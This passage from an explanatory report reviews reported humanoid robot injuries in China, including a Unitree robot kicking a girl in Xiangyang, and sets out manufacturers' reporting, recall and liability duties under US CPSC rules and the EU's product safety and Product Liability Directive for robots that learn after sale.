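In the best-documented case, a Unitree humanoid robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang in November 2025, and she lost four teeth. The museum blamed an operator who had misjudged the safe distance, according to 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). Her mother told the outlet that the family had asked several times for the robot's operating logs and an investigation report but had received neither. The two sides settled in August 2026.

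中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) reports that museums often buy Unitree robots and have them developed further for shows. According to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026), a reporter asked the museum's operating company whether it had done this, and the company replied only that it provided operating services. Without logs, an outsider can't tell whether somebody added a movement after sale or the robot learned it from use.

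The table's other cases come from *机器人表演伤人，谁该负责？* (中国新闻周刊, 胡, 2026), *Humanoid Robot’s Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* (Asianet Newsable, 2026), *Incident 1536* (AI Incident Database) and *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (OECD, 2025).

| Case | What happened | Reported cause | Did learning after sale cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiangyang, November 2025 | A kick knocked out a girl's teeth | Operator error | Probably not, but no logs are public |
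| Motion test in China, reported December 2025 | A robot that was copying a person's movements kicked an engineer | Unclear | Unknown, though live copying is not learning after sale |
| Chengdu, February 2026 | A robot left its preset path and knocked down an elderly spectator | None given | Unknown |
| Linyi, March 2026 | A robot's leg hit a boy who had crossed the safety line | The robot could not break off its routine | Probably not: an ordinary design limit |
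| Shaanxi, March 2026 | A robot's arm hit a boy in the face during a dance | None given | Unknown |
| Urumqi, June 2026 | A roundhouse kick hit a boy in the stomach | Not established | Unknown |

Most of these injuries could have been prevented without knowing anything about the policy. There was no physical barrier in Urumqi or Chengdu, and an engineer told 胡 that many shows don't reduce the robots' force or range of movement for safety. The Linyi robot needed a way to stop mid-kick without falling over.

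In a lawsuit against Figure, a former engineer claims that the company fired him after he warned that its robots could fracture a skull, according to the OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025). The allegation concerns the robots' force and involves no reported injury.

Learning after sale has not been confirmed as the cause of harm in any of these six recalls and six injuries. That is weak evidence of safety, partly because few devices that learn after sale have been in use for long. A Figure robot that began home trials in late 2025 learns in real time, according to Mondaq, a site for legal articles, but most home robots still seem to get new abilities through the manufacturer.

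A record with no known injuries is weak evidence of safety, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 500 devices that learn after sale each performed 20 risky actions a day for a year without a known injury. Over those 3.65 million actions, the 95% upper bound is about one injury per 1.2 million actions. At that rate, the drawer fleet could still cause one injury every six days. If investigators recognised learning as the cause in only one case in ten, the fleet's upper bound would rise to about 1.6 injuries a day. To recognise learning as the cause, investigators need the kind of records that the girl's family in Xiangyang could not get.

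### When a manufacturer has to report

A company that finds a dangerous learned action usually can't fix it without reporting it. In the United States, manufacturers of consumer products have to tell CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that is unsure can normally investigate for up to ten working days first. In 2026, CPSC announced a civil penalty against a treadmill company that had failed to report a fall hazard immediately. The agency can also seek a recall, with a repair, a replacement or a refund.

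A manufacturer can repair a defect with a software update, as in the lawnmower case, but must still report the defect. InsideEVs quotes the car safety regulator NHTSA as likewise saying that a manufacturer whose wireless update mitigates a serious safety defect must also file a recall notice.

Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a manufacturer that has reason to believe a consumer product is dangerous must act immediately, warn consumers and notify the authorities through an online portal. The Machinery Regulation imposes similar duties for the products it covers. If a product causes an accident that kills someone or seriously harms their health, the manufacturer must report the accident without undue delay after learning of it.

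In a recall, the company must contact every affected customer it can identify and normally offer a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund. It must not play down the risk in the recall notice by using words like "voluntary" or "precautionary", or by saying that nobody has reported an accident.

Monitoring makes these duties harder to manage. If the drawer fleet produces 2,020 alarms a day and 20 of them are real, the manufacturer's robots contain evidence of injuries before any employee has looked at it. Recording less would not reliably protect the manufacturer, because US rules also take into account what a company would have known if it had exercised reasonable care. The manufacturer should decide in advance who reviews the sample of clips and what that person must do on the day they see a trapped hand.

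### Who pays when the robot learned it

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It allows an injured person to claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software as a product.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. That defence might well have worked for the maker of a robot that learned to slam drawers two years after sale. The new directive removes it where the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, as long as the cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control, even if it never sends one. The robot's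 maker would therefore be answerable for a bad fleet update and for leaving a known fault unfixed.

On-device learning doesn't exempt the manufacturer from liability. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The recitals also state that continuous learning can substantially modify a product, which is clearer than the Machinery Regulation's reference to a person who carries out the modification.

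One remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control, although EU countries may restrict this defence. It would be weak if a robot that closes drawers trapped someone's fingers, because anyone could foresee that injury.

If the family presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A manufacturer without records has nothing to disclose, but the court can also presume a defect when the family shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Without logs, the manufacturer would struggle to rebut that presumption.

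Robots sold before the directive applies will stay under the old rules, unless perhaps a later update changes them so much that the law treats them as new. The rules also depend on the country, because each EU country has to adopt its own law by 9 December. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, though national courts have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. A manufacturer that sells in several countries should check each one's law.
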